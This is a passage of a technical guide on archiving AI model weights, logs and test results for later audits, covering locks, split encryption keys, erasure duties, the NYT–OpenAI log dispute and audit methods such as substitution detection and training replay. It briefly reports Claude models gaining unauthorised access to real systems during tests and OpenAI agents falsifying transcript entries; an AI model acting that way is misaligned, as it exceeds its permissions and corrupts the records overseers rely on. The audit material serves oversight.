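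When someone lifts a Google event hold in a bucket with a bucket-wide lock, the file's final retention period starts automatically. In a bucket that uses only per-object locks, the file has no lock until someone sets one, so Cohasset tells customers to do so immediately. A laboratory that moved its procedure from the first kind of bucket to the second could leave files unlocked without noticing.

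A project owner can remove Google's block on deleting a project, so Cohasset recommends giving control of the project to a compliance administrator and leaving the daily work to a separate IT administrator who doesn't have permission to delete it. At a laboratory, though, the compliance administrator still works for the company under audit.

### Choosing for each AI record

| Record | Better choice | Reason |
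|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lock | A changed model is a new model, so nobody needs to edit the old file |
| Raw outputs | Lock | What the model wrote during a test is a historical fact |
| Evaluation results | Lock | A correction can go in a new record that refers to the old one |
| Model registry | Audit trail | Entries change as models move from testing to release and retirement |
| Safety documents under revision | Audit trail, plus a lock on each approved version | The timing of a change can matter as much as the final text |
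| Label history | Audit trail | The auditor needs to know which model was in use on each day |

An audit trail would have no advantage over a lock for model weights. To recreate the original version of a 2 TB file after an edit, the system would have to keep either the whole original or the old value of every weight that changed, and further training can change nearly all the weights.

The choice is less clear for evaluation results, because laboratories do find mistakes in them. Suppose the laboratory discovers that 6 of the 43 attempts its scorer passed should have failed. The corrected score is 37 of 250, or 14.8%, just below the 15% threshold. With an audit trail, someone who opens the record sees 14.8% and may never look at its history. If the record is locked, the original score stays in place, and the laboratory adds a second record with the new score, the reason for the change and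 the hash of the first. An auditor will want to examine this correction because it removes the need for extra safeguards, and two separate records make it harder to overlook.

A registry would be almost useless if staff had to search thousands of locked entries to find a model's current status. The laboratory can test the audit trail by adding a dummy entry, changing it twice, deleting it, and asking a colleague to recreate the original from the trail alone. The auditor can repeat this test, then reconstruct the registry for a past date and compare it with the archive's receipts for that day.

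The SEC's rule doesn't expressly require the audit trail to be write-once. An administrator who can edit both the registry and its trail could therefore change the registry and adjust the trail to match. Cohasset points out that a firm can keep an everyday system's audit trail in locked storage for extra protection. An AI laboratory should do this for every trail and send each entry to the archive as it occurs. Staff can then update the registry without anyone being able to alter the record of past changes.

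For labels, a versioned bucket with a default lock already does most of this.

### Where AI records differ from financial ones

Both sides of a trade keep records, so a broker who alters a record of a sale risks contradicting the buyer's copy or the customer's statement. If the records disagree, an examiner has reason to be suspicious and can ask for the write-once version. This helps explain why SEC staff can usually work from the everyday copy.

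Nobody outside a laboratory has a copy of its internal safety test results, so if the laboratory changed a score in its everyday system, the auditor would have no outside record to compare it with. The auditor should therefore take weights and test results from the locked copy every time, not only when something seems suspicious, and use the everyday copy only for searching. A laboratory can create something like an outside record by having an outside evaluator keep its own results, or by publishing a hash on the day of the test.

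An examiner can sort a spreadsheet of trades on an ordinary laptop, but model weights could never meet the SEC's demand for a form that people can read, because no one can make sense of a trillion numbers by reading them. The equivalent requirement for weights is that the auditor can run the model, which takes working software and a large number of processors. Weights are also more expensive to back up. A broker can copy a year of order tickets cheaply, but weights are far larger, and every extra copy needs the same protection against theft as the original.

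The SEC also tells brokers which records to create. FINRA could fault three of the firms for missing records because a rule required them. Much of what an AI auditor would want is not required by any such rule. Before adopting either a lock or an audit trail, a laboratory should therefore write its own list of the records that each test and release must produce, and lock that list first.

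## Reconcile retention with secrecy and duties to delete

A laboratory that locks weights and logs for ten years also has to guard them for ten years. During that time a user, a regulator or a court may tell it to delete some of them, which a strict lock prevents. If the laboratory encrypts a file before locking it, though, it can later make the file unreadable by destroying the key. Anyone else who controls the key can do the same, including a manager who wants to hide something from auditors.

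### Each copy is another target

The laboratory should encrypt the model's weights under a different key from the rest of the evidence package. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million (RAND, 2024). Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the processors to run it. The package also contains the architecture and serving software, so a thief who could decrypt all of it would need only the processors.

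RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hardening the interfaces through which programs use them. The EU's code of practice, published a year later, adds encryption with at least 256-bit security and a register of every device and location that stores a model's weights.

An archive adds at least two copies, which seems to go against this advice. The theft of weights can't be undone, and the archive may include versions that testers stripped of their safety measures, which are more dangerous than anything the laboratory released. After the laboratory retires a model, the archive may be the only place left to steal it from.

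Deleting the archived copy of a model in service would barely reduce the risk of theft, because the model already sits on many machines that have to stay online. The archive is also easier to protect than those machines, because people seldom need to read it. A stolen model usually loses value as newer ones overtake it, but any ability it has to help design a weapon stays dangerous.

The number of encrypted copies matters less than the number of places where someone could find the key or the decrypted weights. The laboratory can encrypt the files on a machine with no network connection, then give the encrypted files to two storage companies that never receive the key. It should keep only offline copies of the most dangerous versions. LTO tape cartridges, which are common in data centres, come in a write-once version, and one LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB. RAND points out that the large size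 of model files makes theft over a network easier to notice, but a cartridge is small enough to carry away in a pocket, so it needs to be kept in a vault.

Encrypting first also prevents the auditor from gradually obtaining the model through monthly spot checks, because encrypted chunks reveal nothing about the weights without the key.

### A key that takes three people to rebuild

One person with the whole key could sell it, lose it or die. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it.

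Suppose the key is 42. Software picks two random numbers, say 15 and 8, and computes 42 + 15x + 8x² for each holder, with x running from 1 to 5. It divides each result by 97, a prime number, and keeps only the remainder.

| x | Holder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory's head of security | 65 |
| 2 | A member of the laboratory's board | 7 |
| 3 | The auditor | 62 |
| 4 | A law firm | 36 |
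| 5 | A public body | 26 |

The first three holders can rebuild the key by computing 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236 and taking the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because each of the 97 possible keys fits their two shares equally well. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime, but the method is the same.

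Anyone who controls three shares can open the archive alone, or ruin it by destroying those shares, because only two would remain. The laboratory should therefore hold no more than two shares. The three outsiders could then rebuild the key without the laboratory's consent, but they would still need the encrypted files, which the storage companies should release only under an agreed procedure.

Splitting the key also protects against accidental loss. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share over ten years, independently of the others, the chance of losing the key is about 0.9%. It would be 10% with a single holder and 41% if all five shares were needed to recover it.

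The key is most at risk when three holders combine their shares, because the machine they use then has the whole key. They should do this on an offline computer and wipe it afterwards. If the key still leaks, a thief who has copied the locked file can read it, and the laboratory can't delete the original or re-encrypt it in place. Each package needs its own key so that one leaked key exposes only one model.

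### Destroying a locked archive without touching it

Suppose a laboratory encrypts its weights with a key in AWS's key-management service and locks the files until 2036. In 2028 an administrator schedules the key for deletion, and AWS deletes it after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, chosen by the customer. Nobody can then read the weights, even though the files are still locked, their version IDs match the receipt and the encrypted data passes every spot check.

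If the laboratory had imported its own key into the service, the administrator could have removed it immediately. S3's default encryption avoids this danger because Amazon manages the keys and customers can't delete them. But this encryption does little to stop a thief with a stolen password, since S3 decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it.

Keys therefore need retention rules of their own:

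- The holders keep their shares for at least a year longer than the last lock on any file that depends on them.
- For keys in a cloud service, an organisation-wide policy blocks deletion, and nobody on the archive team can change that policy.
- When a holder leaves, the others create a new set of shares for the same key. Everyone then destroys the old set, because any three old shares would still work.
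- Every quarter, three holders decrypt one randomly chosen file and compare its hash with the manifest.

The manifest should contain hashes of both the encrypted and the unencrypted files. An auditor can use the hashes of the encrypted files to check the archive without a key, and the key holders can use the hashes of the unencrypted files to confirm that they have decrypted the right model.

Key destruction also gives the laboratory a way to dispose of a locked model that turns out to be too dangerous to keep. If the five holders agree, they can destroy their shares within a day. Outsiders hold three of the shares so that the laboratory can't do this alone.

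### When users ask for erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. The company must normally respond within a month. Fines for violating this right can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A laboratory that locks readable customer chats for ten years could not obey a valid request.

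The right has exceptions, and three of them could matter for an archive:

- **Legal duties.** A company can keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep. This wouldn't help much with chats, because the EU code's ten-year periods cover documents about a model, and an American court order isn't EU law.
- **Legal claims.** A company can keep data that it needs to bring or defend a claim. This could cover the logs of a particular incident, but hardly every conversation in case somebody sues.
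- **Archiving in the public interest.** This applies only if erasure would seriously impair the archive's purpose. It is doubtful whether a private company's audit archive qualifies.

The argument for keeping logs is that nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, gave the opposite view in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." Deleting conversations prevents a company from leaking or misusing them later.

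Separate keys allow a compromise between retention and deletion. The recorder encrypts each conversation with its own key before sending it to locked storage, then encrypts all of a user's conversation keys with a key for that user. If the user deletes a chat, the laboratory destroys that conversation's key. If the user closes the account, the laboratory destroys the user's key, which makes all of that user's chats unreadable. At 32 bytes each, a billion user keys take up only 32 GB.

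The table of keys has to stay outside locked storage. If the laboratory put it in a bucket with versioning, each deleted key would survive in an older version. Backups also preserve deleted keys, so the laboratory should overwrite them within 30 days. User names and email addresses should not appear in object names or metadata, which these keys do not encrypt. Deleting a key also does not undo training that the laboratory has already done on a conversation.

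Regulators may not treat making encrypted data practically inaccessible as full erasure. In 2018, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, wrote about blockchains that this comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not call the two identical. A laboratory should ask its own regulator before relying on the method.

A dishonest laboratory could destroy the encryption keys to damaging conversations and claim that the users had asked for it. The laboratory should therefore record each time it destroys a key in a locked log, with the time, a reason and a random identifier in place of the user's name. If users delete about 2% of conversations in a typical month but 30% of those from the week of an incident have become unreadable, the auditor should ask for the original deletion requests.

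### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked, normally within 30 days.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI never said it would, and in her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May she told it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

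OpenAI objected that the few conversations it deleted could add little to the tens of billions it already kept, and that the court should not override users' privacy based on speculation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May sets out these arguments and leaves the duty to preserve user data in place. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that duty in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

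His reasoning matters for any audit that relies on logs. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain something harmful, and users delete half of those but only 5% of the others. An auditor will find 500 harmful conversations among about 950,000, or one in 1,900, although the true rate was one in 1,000. Sampling more of the surviving logs would not correct the error.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company carried out the order by storing the chats in a separate system under legal hold, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access. The order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing any of their data.

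OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed.

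### The motion over deleted logs

The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI delivered it in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

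On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it:

- deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit
- compressed tens of billions more, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them
- kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, including over a million of those chosen for the sample, which it replaced with others
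- replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error"
- told the court that it could not search its logs, although it had already built tools to do so.

They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their articles. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

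An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (MTSU, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its formal answer in August, OpenAI said that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that they had based the motion on practices that are routine in heavily contested cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

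Wang first responded by asking both sides for a briefing schedule, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). As of late November, OpenAI's own timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, listed no ruling on the motion. In the same timeline, OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

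OpenAI is using the disputed sample in its defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, the roughly 1.7 million replaced conversations would have contained about two more. Their actual rate may have been much higher, but nobody can check that from the replacements.

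A laboratory can avoid some of this by taking measurements from conversations before anyone deletes them. Each day, it could count the conversations that triggered each safety filter and lock the totals against changes. The totals contain no personal data, so they can stay in the archive for ten years, and an auditor can compare them with the logs that survive. An auditor would still need the conversations to answer a question that nobody had thought of at the time, such as how often the model quoted a particular newspaper.

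Separate keys would also make a preservation order easier to follow. The laboratory would stop destroying keys, move those for deleted chats into a store that only its legal team can open, and destroy them when the order ends. If each key is labeled with a region, the laboratory can destroy the keys for an exempt region first, as with the exception for Europe. Someone should also search a sample of the old logs every year, because unsearchable logs are of little use to an auditor.

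### Orders to destroy data and models

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. The settlement does not require it to destroy any model.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete photos and face data that it had kept or used without proper consent, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to do the same with data from children who had used its weight-loss app. A 2023 settlement also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete their copies. A similar order against an AI laboratory could cover copies that an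 auditor or a second storage company holds.

The argument for such orders is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. An archived copy weakens the penalty because the company could quietly restore the model. The argument against them is that destruction also removes evidence. Once the files are gone, an auditor can't compare them with a later model to see whether it learned from the same pirated books.

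The data manifest preserves part of that evidence, because an auditor can still use its hashes to check other data sets for exact copies. When a model is destroyed, the laboratory should ask to keep the hashes, the lineage record and the evaluation results.

### When an order meets a strict lock

Suppose an order gives a laboratory 90 days to destroy a model whose weights are locked in compliance mode until 2036. Neither the laboratory nor AWS support can shorten the lock. Closing the AWS account would also destroy everything else in it, and might still miss the deadline because AWS waits 90 days after closure before deleting the data.

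If the laboratory encrypted the weights itself, it can destroy the key. US government guidance on wiping storage media accepts this method if the data was encrypted before it reached the media and no copy of the key survives. An order may define destruction more strictly, so the laboratory should get the FTC's or the court's agreement in writing.

A laboratory that locked unencrypted weights has no good option if it must delete them. It can cut off all access and ask for more time, but American courts generally don't excuse a company that made itself unable to comply. Locking data after learning that someone disputes the laboratory's right to hold it would look especially bad. Disputed data should have only a legal hold, which the laboratory can remove once a court allows it.

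When an order to destroy arrives, the laboratory should work in this order:

1. Check whether another order requires it to keep the same files. If so, it asks the courts to resolve the conflict before destroying anything.
2. Use the manifests and lineage records to find every copy and every model derived from the data, including copies with outside holders.
3. Agree in writing on which hashes and test results it may keep.
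4. Have an outsider watch as all five holders destroy their shares. Destroying three would be enough in theory, but only if nobody had made a copy.
5. Delete any unlocked copies, and lock a signed record of what it destroyed and under whose order.

The encrypted files stay in storage until their locks expire, and the laboratory keeps paying for them.

### Choices for each class of data

| Data | Lock | Keys | Period |
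|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights and evaluated versions | Compliance mode | One key per package, split three of five | 10 years after release |
| Versions without safety measures | Write-once tape in a vault | One key per package, split three of five | 10 years after release |
| Training samples | Compliance mode | One key per package, split three of five | 2 years after release |
| Documents, manifests and receipts | Compliance mode | Managed by the storage company | 10 years after release |
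| Raw outputs of dangerous-capability tests | Compliance mode | One key per test series, split three of five | 10 years after release |
| Customer conversations | Compliance mode | One key per conversation | 6 months, longer after an incident |
| Daily totals and records of destroyed keys | Compliance mode | Managed by the storage company | 10 years |
| Training data in a legal dispute | Legal hold only | One key per data set | Until the dispute ends |

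If the encryption key is split among several holders, the laboratory can lock the weights for the full ten years from the start, because the holders can still destroy the key in an emergency. Otherwise, it should use short locks and keep extending them. Documents and manifests rarely need such secrecy, and for them losing a key is a worse risk than theft.

The six-month retention period for customer conversations is a judgement, not a legal standard. It gives the laboratory time to notice most incidents without building up years of private chats. After an incident, the laboratory has to extend the lock on the relevant conversations, stop its software from destroying their encryption keys, and have a legal basis for refusing any user who asks for erasure in the meantime.

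## Run an audit from the archive

An auditor in 2028 wants to know whether a laboratory released the same model it tested in 2026. If the archive is in good order, the auditor can have the 2 TB of weights retrieved, checked and running within a day or two. Interpreting the results takes longer, because even a perfect copy may not give the same answers the original gave in 2026.

| Step | What success shows | What failure looks like |
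|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the 2026 hash from an outside source | The laboratory committed to one exact package by that date | Only the laboratory can supply the hash, or the log has two for one release |
| 2. Retrieve the package | The files still exist and staff can find them | A version in the receipt is missing, or nobody can decrypt it |
| 3. Hash every file | The files have not changed since 2026 | A hash differs, or the manifest lists a file that nobody has |
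| 4. Restore the runtime | People outside the original team can run the model | The software does not start on any available processor |
| 5. Repeat a recorded evaluation | The recorded score is plausible for these weights | Chance and hardware cannot explain the gap |
| 6. Run new tests | What the model can do when tested with 2028 methods | The model has a skill that the 2026 report ruled out |
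| 7. Compare with the model people used | Customers received this model | The service's answers do not fit the archived weights |

The auditor should get the hash before asking for the weights, so that the laboratory can't supply a hash computed from a false file. If the laboratory published only one root a week, it also has to supply the short proof that connects the package to that week's root.

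Retrieval can fail even when every file is intact, because staff may not know what they have. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An auditor can guard against such gaps by comparing the files with the list of numbered runs instead of relying on the laboratory's search.

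If one of the 50 weight files has the wrong hash, the auditor should check the second copy, which another storage company holds. If that copy has the right hash, someone or something changed the first copy, and the audit can continue with the second. If both copies have the same wrong hash, the mistake probably happened before the upload. The laboratory may have hashed one file and uploaded another, and it has to explain what happened.

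### Why the same weights can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At a temperature of 1.0, the software picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, so repeating a test produces different text. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, but the text can still vary because processors round numbers as they add them.

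For example, suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they do a huge number of additions for each token, and different types of processor group the additions differently. The grouping can also depend on how many requests the processor handles together, a practice called *batching*. An auditor who sends one prompt at a time may therefore get a different answer than a customer did when the same prompt was batched with fifty others.

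These differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the software picks, and all the text after it may differ. Storing the weights in a lower-precision format has a larger effect, because it changes the weights themselves.

Faults in the serving software can do more damage. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September:

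- One bug sent some requests to servers configured for longer inputs. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that the model should rarely produce, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token.

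Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. None of the bugs was in the weights, so an auditor who ran those weights on working software would find nothing wrong and might dismiss the users' complaints. To reproduce the fault, the auditor needs the serving software and server settings from those days. The archive therefore needs to include every version of both that the laboratory deployed, with dates.

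### How close the results should be

If the recorded score is 43 passes out of 250 and the scorer is ordinary code, running the archived scorer on the archived outputs should give exactly 43 again. The auditor can do this on a laptop before loading the model, and it will expose a score that somebody made up.

The score from new answers will vary by chance. If the model's true pass rate is about 17%, two runs of 250 attempts will differ by less than 6.6 percentage points about 95% of the time, so 27 to 59 passes in a new run would be consistent with the recorded 43. Making 2,500 new attempts narrows the margin only to 4.9 points, because the 2026 score came from a small sample. But the larger run also measures the model's true pass rate on those tasks to within about 1.5 points, which may be enough to settle whether that rate was above the laboratory's 15% threshold.

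Comparing results task by task can reveal a substitution that doesn't show in the total score. Suppose the model passed a task on all five attempts in 2026 and fails all five in 2028. For any fixed pass rate, the chance of this happening on a given task is at most 1 in 1,024. In a set of 50 tasks, one such reversal could be chance, but three almost certainly have another cause.

The auditor can also avoid the randomness of token sampling by having the software feed the model a fixed text and record the probability the model assigns to each token. The laboratory should run this test on two types of processor when it archives the model, and lock both sets of results. The gap between the two sets is the tolerance for hardware differences. If an audit in 2028 finds a gap ten times as large, the auditor should look for a wrong setting or a different model.

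The same calculation helps test old transcripts. If someone rewrote a model's answer by hand, the new passages will often contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The check would not catch entries that the model itself falsified, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Matching the archive to the public service

Laboratory staff can hash the weights on randomly chosen servers while the auditor watches, but this covers only the day of the visit. An auditor who has the original weights can also test the service from outside, using methods developed mostly for customers who suspect a reseller of substituting a cheaper model.

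*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, compared with a typical answer from that model. A legitimate change, such as a new temperature or system prompt, shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

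Because the method works on stored text, an auditor can use it even after the service has closed. Somebody outside the laboratory should send the model a few hundred prompts on release day and every month afterwards, then lock the answers so that nobody can change them. In 2028 the auditor can score those answers with the archived weights. The prompts should resemble ordinary use and come from ordinary accounts. Otherwise the laboratory could recognise them and send them to the approved model while giving everyone else a different one.

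*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service runs the model it advertises by asking about facts at the edge of that model's knowledge, including questions the model repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. The test caught all 155 attempted substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Of 28 services tested in the field, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model.

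An inconsistent result doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs, because the providers used different number formats and low-level software. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider. Its alternative, which compares the tools a model chooses for a set of tasks, correctly distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

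With a false alarm rate of 6.9% per check, monthly checks would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A single bad result should therefore lead to a second test, and repeated bad results to an inspection of the servers.

Cryptographic proofs give much stronger evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular answer, without revealing them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single H100 processor generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens per second. Anyone can check the proof for a typical request in about 17 seconds without the weights. The only earlier proof for this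 model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Even so, FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, so a laboratory would not want to prove every answer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique to check a small fraction of requests and reports a slowdown of less than 1%. With FlashProve, proving one answer in 10,000 would also add less than 1% to the processor time. If another model wrote 10% of all answers, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. The auditor has to choose the sample after the laboratory has sent the answers, because a laboratory that knew the sample in advance could use the right model only for those answers.

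FlashProve's commitment differs from the SHA-256 hash in the manifest, so someone has to create the commitment from the archived files while the auditor watches. Creating it took about 39 minutes for Maverick. FlashProve includes a paper, a machine-checked protocol and working code, and Anthropic does not promise that they agree exactly.

### Checking the training with ReplayAudit

An auditor who has matched the tested, archived and released weights still doesn't know how the laboratory trained them. ReplayAudit, the system from Xia and colleagues, checks a training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. The trainer must not know in advance which parts the auditor will choose. The procedure works as follows:

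1. Before training, the customer and the trainer agree on the base model, settings and data, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the trainer hashes a record of every step. The record covers the data used, the resulting state, the *loss* (a measure of the model's error) and the size of the change to the weights. The trainer also saves the full training state every few steps.
3. After the last step, the trainer seals the records by giving the auditor a single hash that covers all of them.
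4. The auditor then uses fresh random numbers to choose steps.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last full state before it, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results with the sealed records.

If the auditor chose the steps before the records were sealed, the trainer could correct the records for those steps and leave the rest false. The full design therefore takes its random numbers from a public service that publishes them at fixed times, so neither side can influence the choice. The version that Xia and colleagues tested generated them locally.

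Suppose a run has 200 steps and the auditor samples 10. If 5 steps are bad, the chance that the sample misses them all is 195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191, or 77.2%, so the chance of catching at least one is 22.8%. That chance is 5.0% with 1 bad step and 40.9% with 10.

The actual odds can be better, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the saved state and the chosen step. In one set of 200-step trials, the trainer saved the state every five steps and skipped five updates. An auditor who chose ten steps at random had a 55% chance of covering at least one skipped update.

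ReplayAudit can also direct more of the checks at suspicious steps. It ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight changes are, and takes about 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15%. Xia and colleagues tested this on 100-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using samples large enough to give a 90% chance of choosing a bad step:

| What the trainer did wrong | Uniform sample | Targeted sample | Change in audit time |
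|---|---|---|---|
| Used four times the learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Used four times the learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped 5 updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

None of the skipped updates ranked among the most unusual steps, so targeting those steps wasted most of the checks. A dishonest trainer could also report smoother numbers to avoid attention. The savings would be harder to achieve in a real audit, because the researchers used their knowledge of where the bad steps were to set the sample sizes. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect should probably choose most steps uniformly at random.

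In a complete trial on a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers planted a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. Seven of the audit's ten targets passed before it reached step 35, where the trainer had reported no change to the weights. Repeating the step gave a change of 0.085, so the audit rejected the run and stopped. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks caught the other two faults.

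The comparison allows no rounding differences. Xia and colleagues achieved an exact match over 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the auditor had to use the same type of processor and the same software as the trainer. Making training exactly repeatable and keeping records also slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

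An earlier system from 2021, Proof-of-Learning, also repeated parts of a training run, starting with those that changed the weights most, but it accepted results that were only approximately equal. Later research found security weaknesses in it, and Xia and colleagues note that a cheating trainer can accumulate small changes that each fall within such a tolerance. Some other designs use cryptographic proofs of training steps, which can keep the data private but take a lot of computation. Others rely on processors with protected areas that the operator cannot tamper with.

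### From fine-tuning to a frontier model

The runs in the ReplayAudit study lasted at most a few hundred steps, used one processor and trained a small add-on to a model. Frontier pretraining changes every weight and uses thousands of processors for weeks. Some of those processors will fail, and the cluster may then divide the work differently, which can change the rounding. The study does not show that such a run can be repeated exactly.

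A laboratory also could not keep a 14 TB training state every five steps until the end of the run. Instead, it could publish a hash of each checkpoint as it trains. After it has published the hashes of two consecutive checkpoints, the auditor would decide at random whether the laboratory must keep the first checkpoint and the data used between them. The auditor has to decide within hours, before the clean-up script deletes the checkpoint.

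In an example from MLCommons, a cluster with 16,000 processors saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. Repeating 20 of those intervals would take the whole cluster 3.1 hours and cost about $100,000 at $2 per processor-hour. If the developer had departed from its stated method during 10% of the intervals, the audit would have an 88% chance of catching it. For 1% of the intervals, the chance falls to 18%. The audit would almost certainly miss harmful data that the developer slipped into a few steps.

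Even a perfect repeat shows only that the trainer followed its own records for the steps the auditor checked. The trainer would still pass the audit if the agreed data set was harmful.

### Who runs the model, and who chooses the tests

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that auditors reach better conclusions if they can see logs, code and evaluations, but that every extra person with access could leak them. An internal audit team that reports to the board reduces that risk, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. To protect sensitive material, they suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a clean room, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

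A clean room on the laboratory's premises seems the best choice for archived weights. The weights stay in the building on machines with no network connection. The auditor's staff start the software and enter the commands, while the laboratory's staff watch and check that nothing confidential leaves the room. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each, so few auditors could run it on their own equipment anyway.

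The auditor should choose which packages, runs and training steps to examine, using random numbers drawn after the laboratory has committed to its records. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach to checking how companies use their processors. Its main plan is to rerun random samples of previously committed records on machines with no network connection.

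A laboratory that sees the questions in a new test can train its next model to answer them. In August 2026 the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or receiving the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the test relied on *hardware attestation*, in which a processor provides evidence of what software it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, but the arrangement still required some trust in Google, and the public did not get a safety score.

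### What the public may not see

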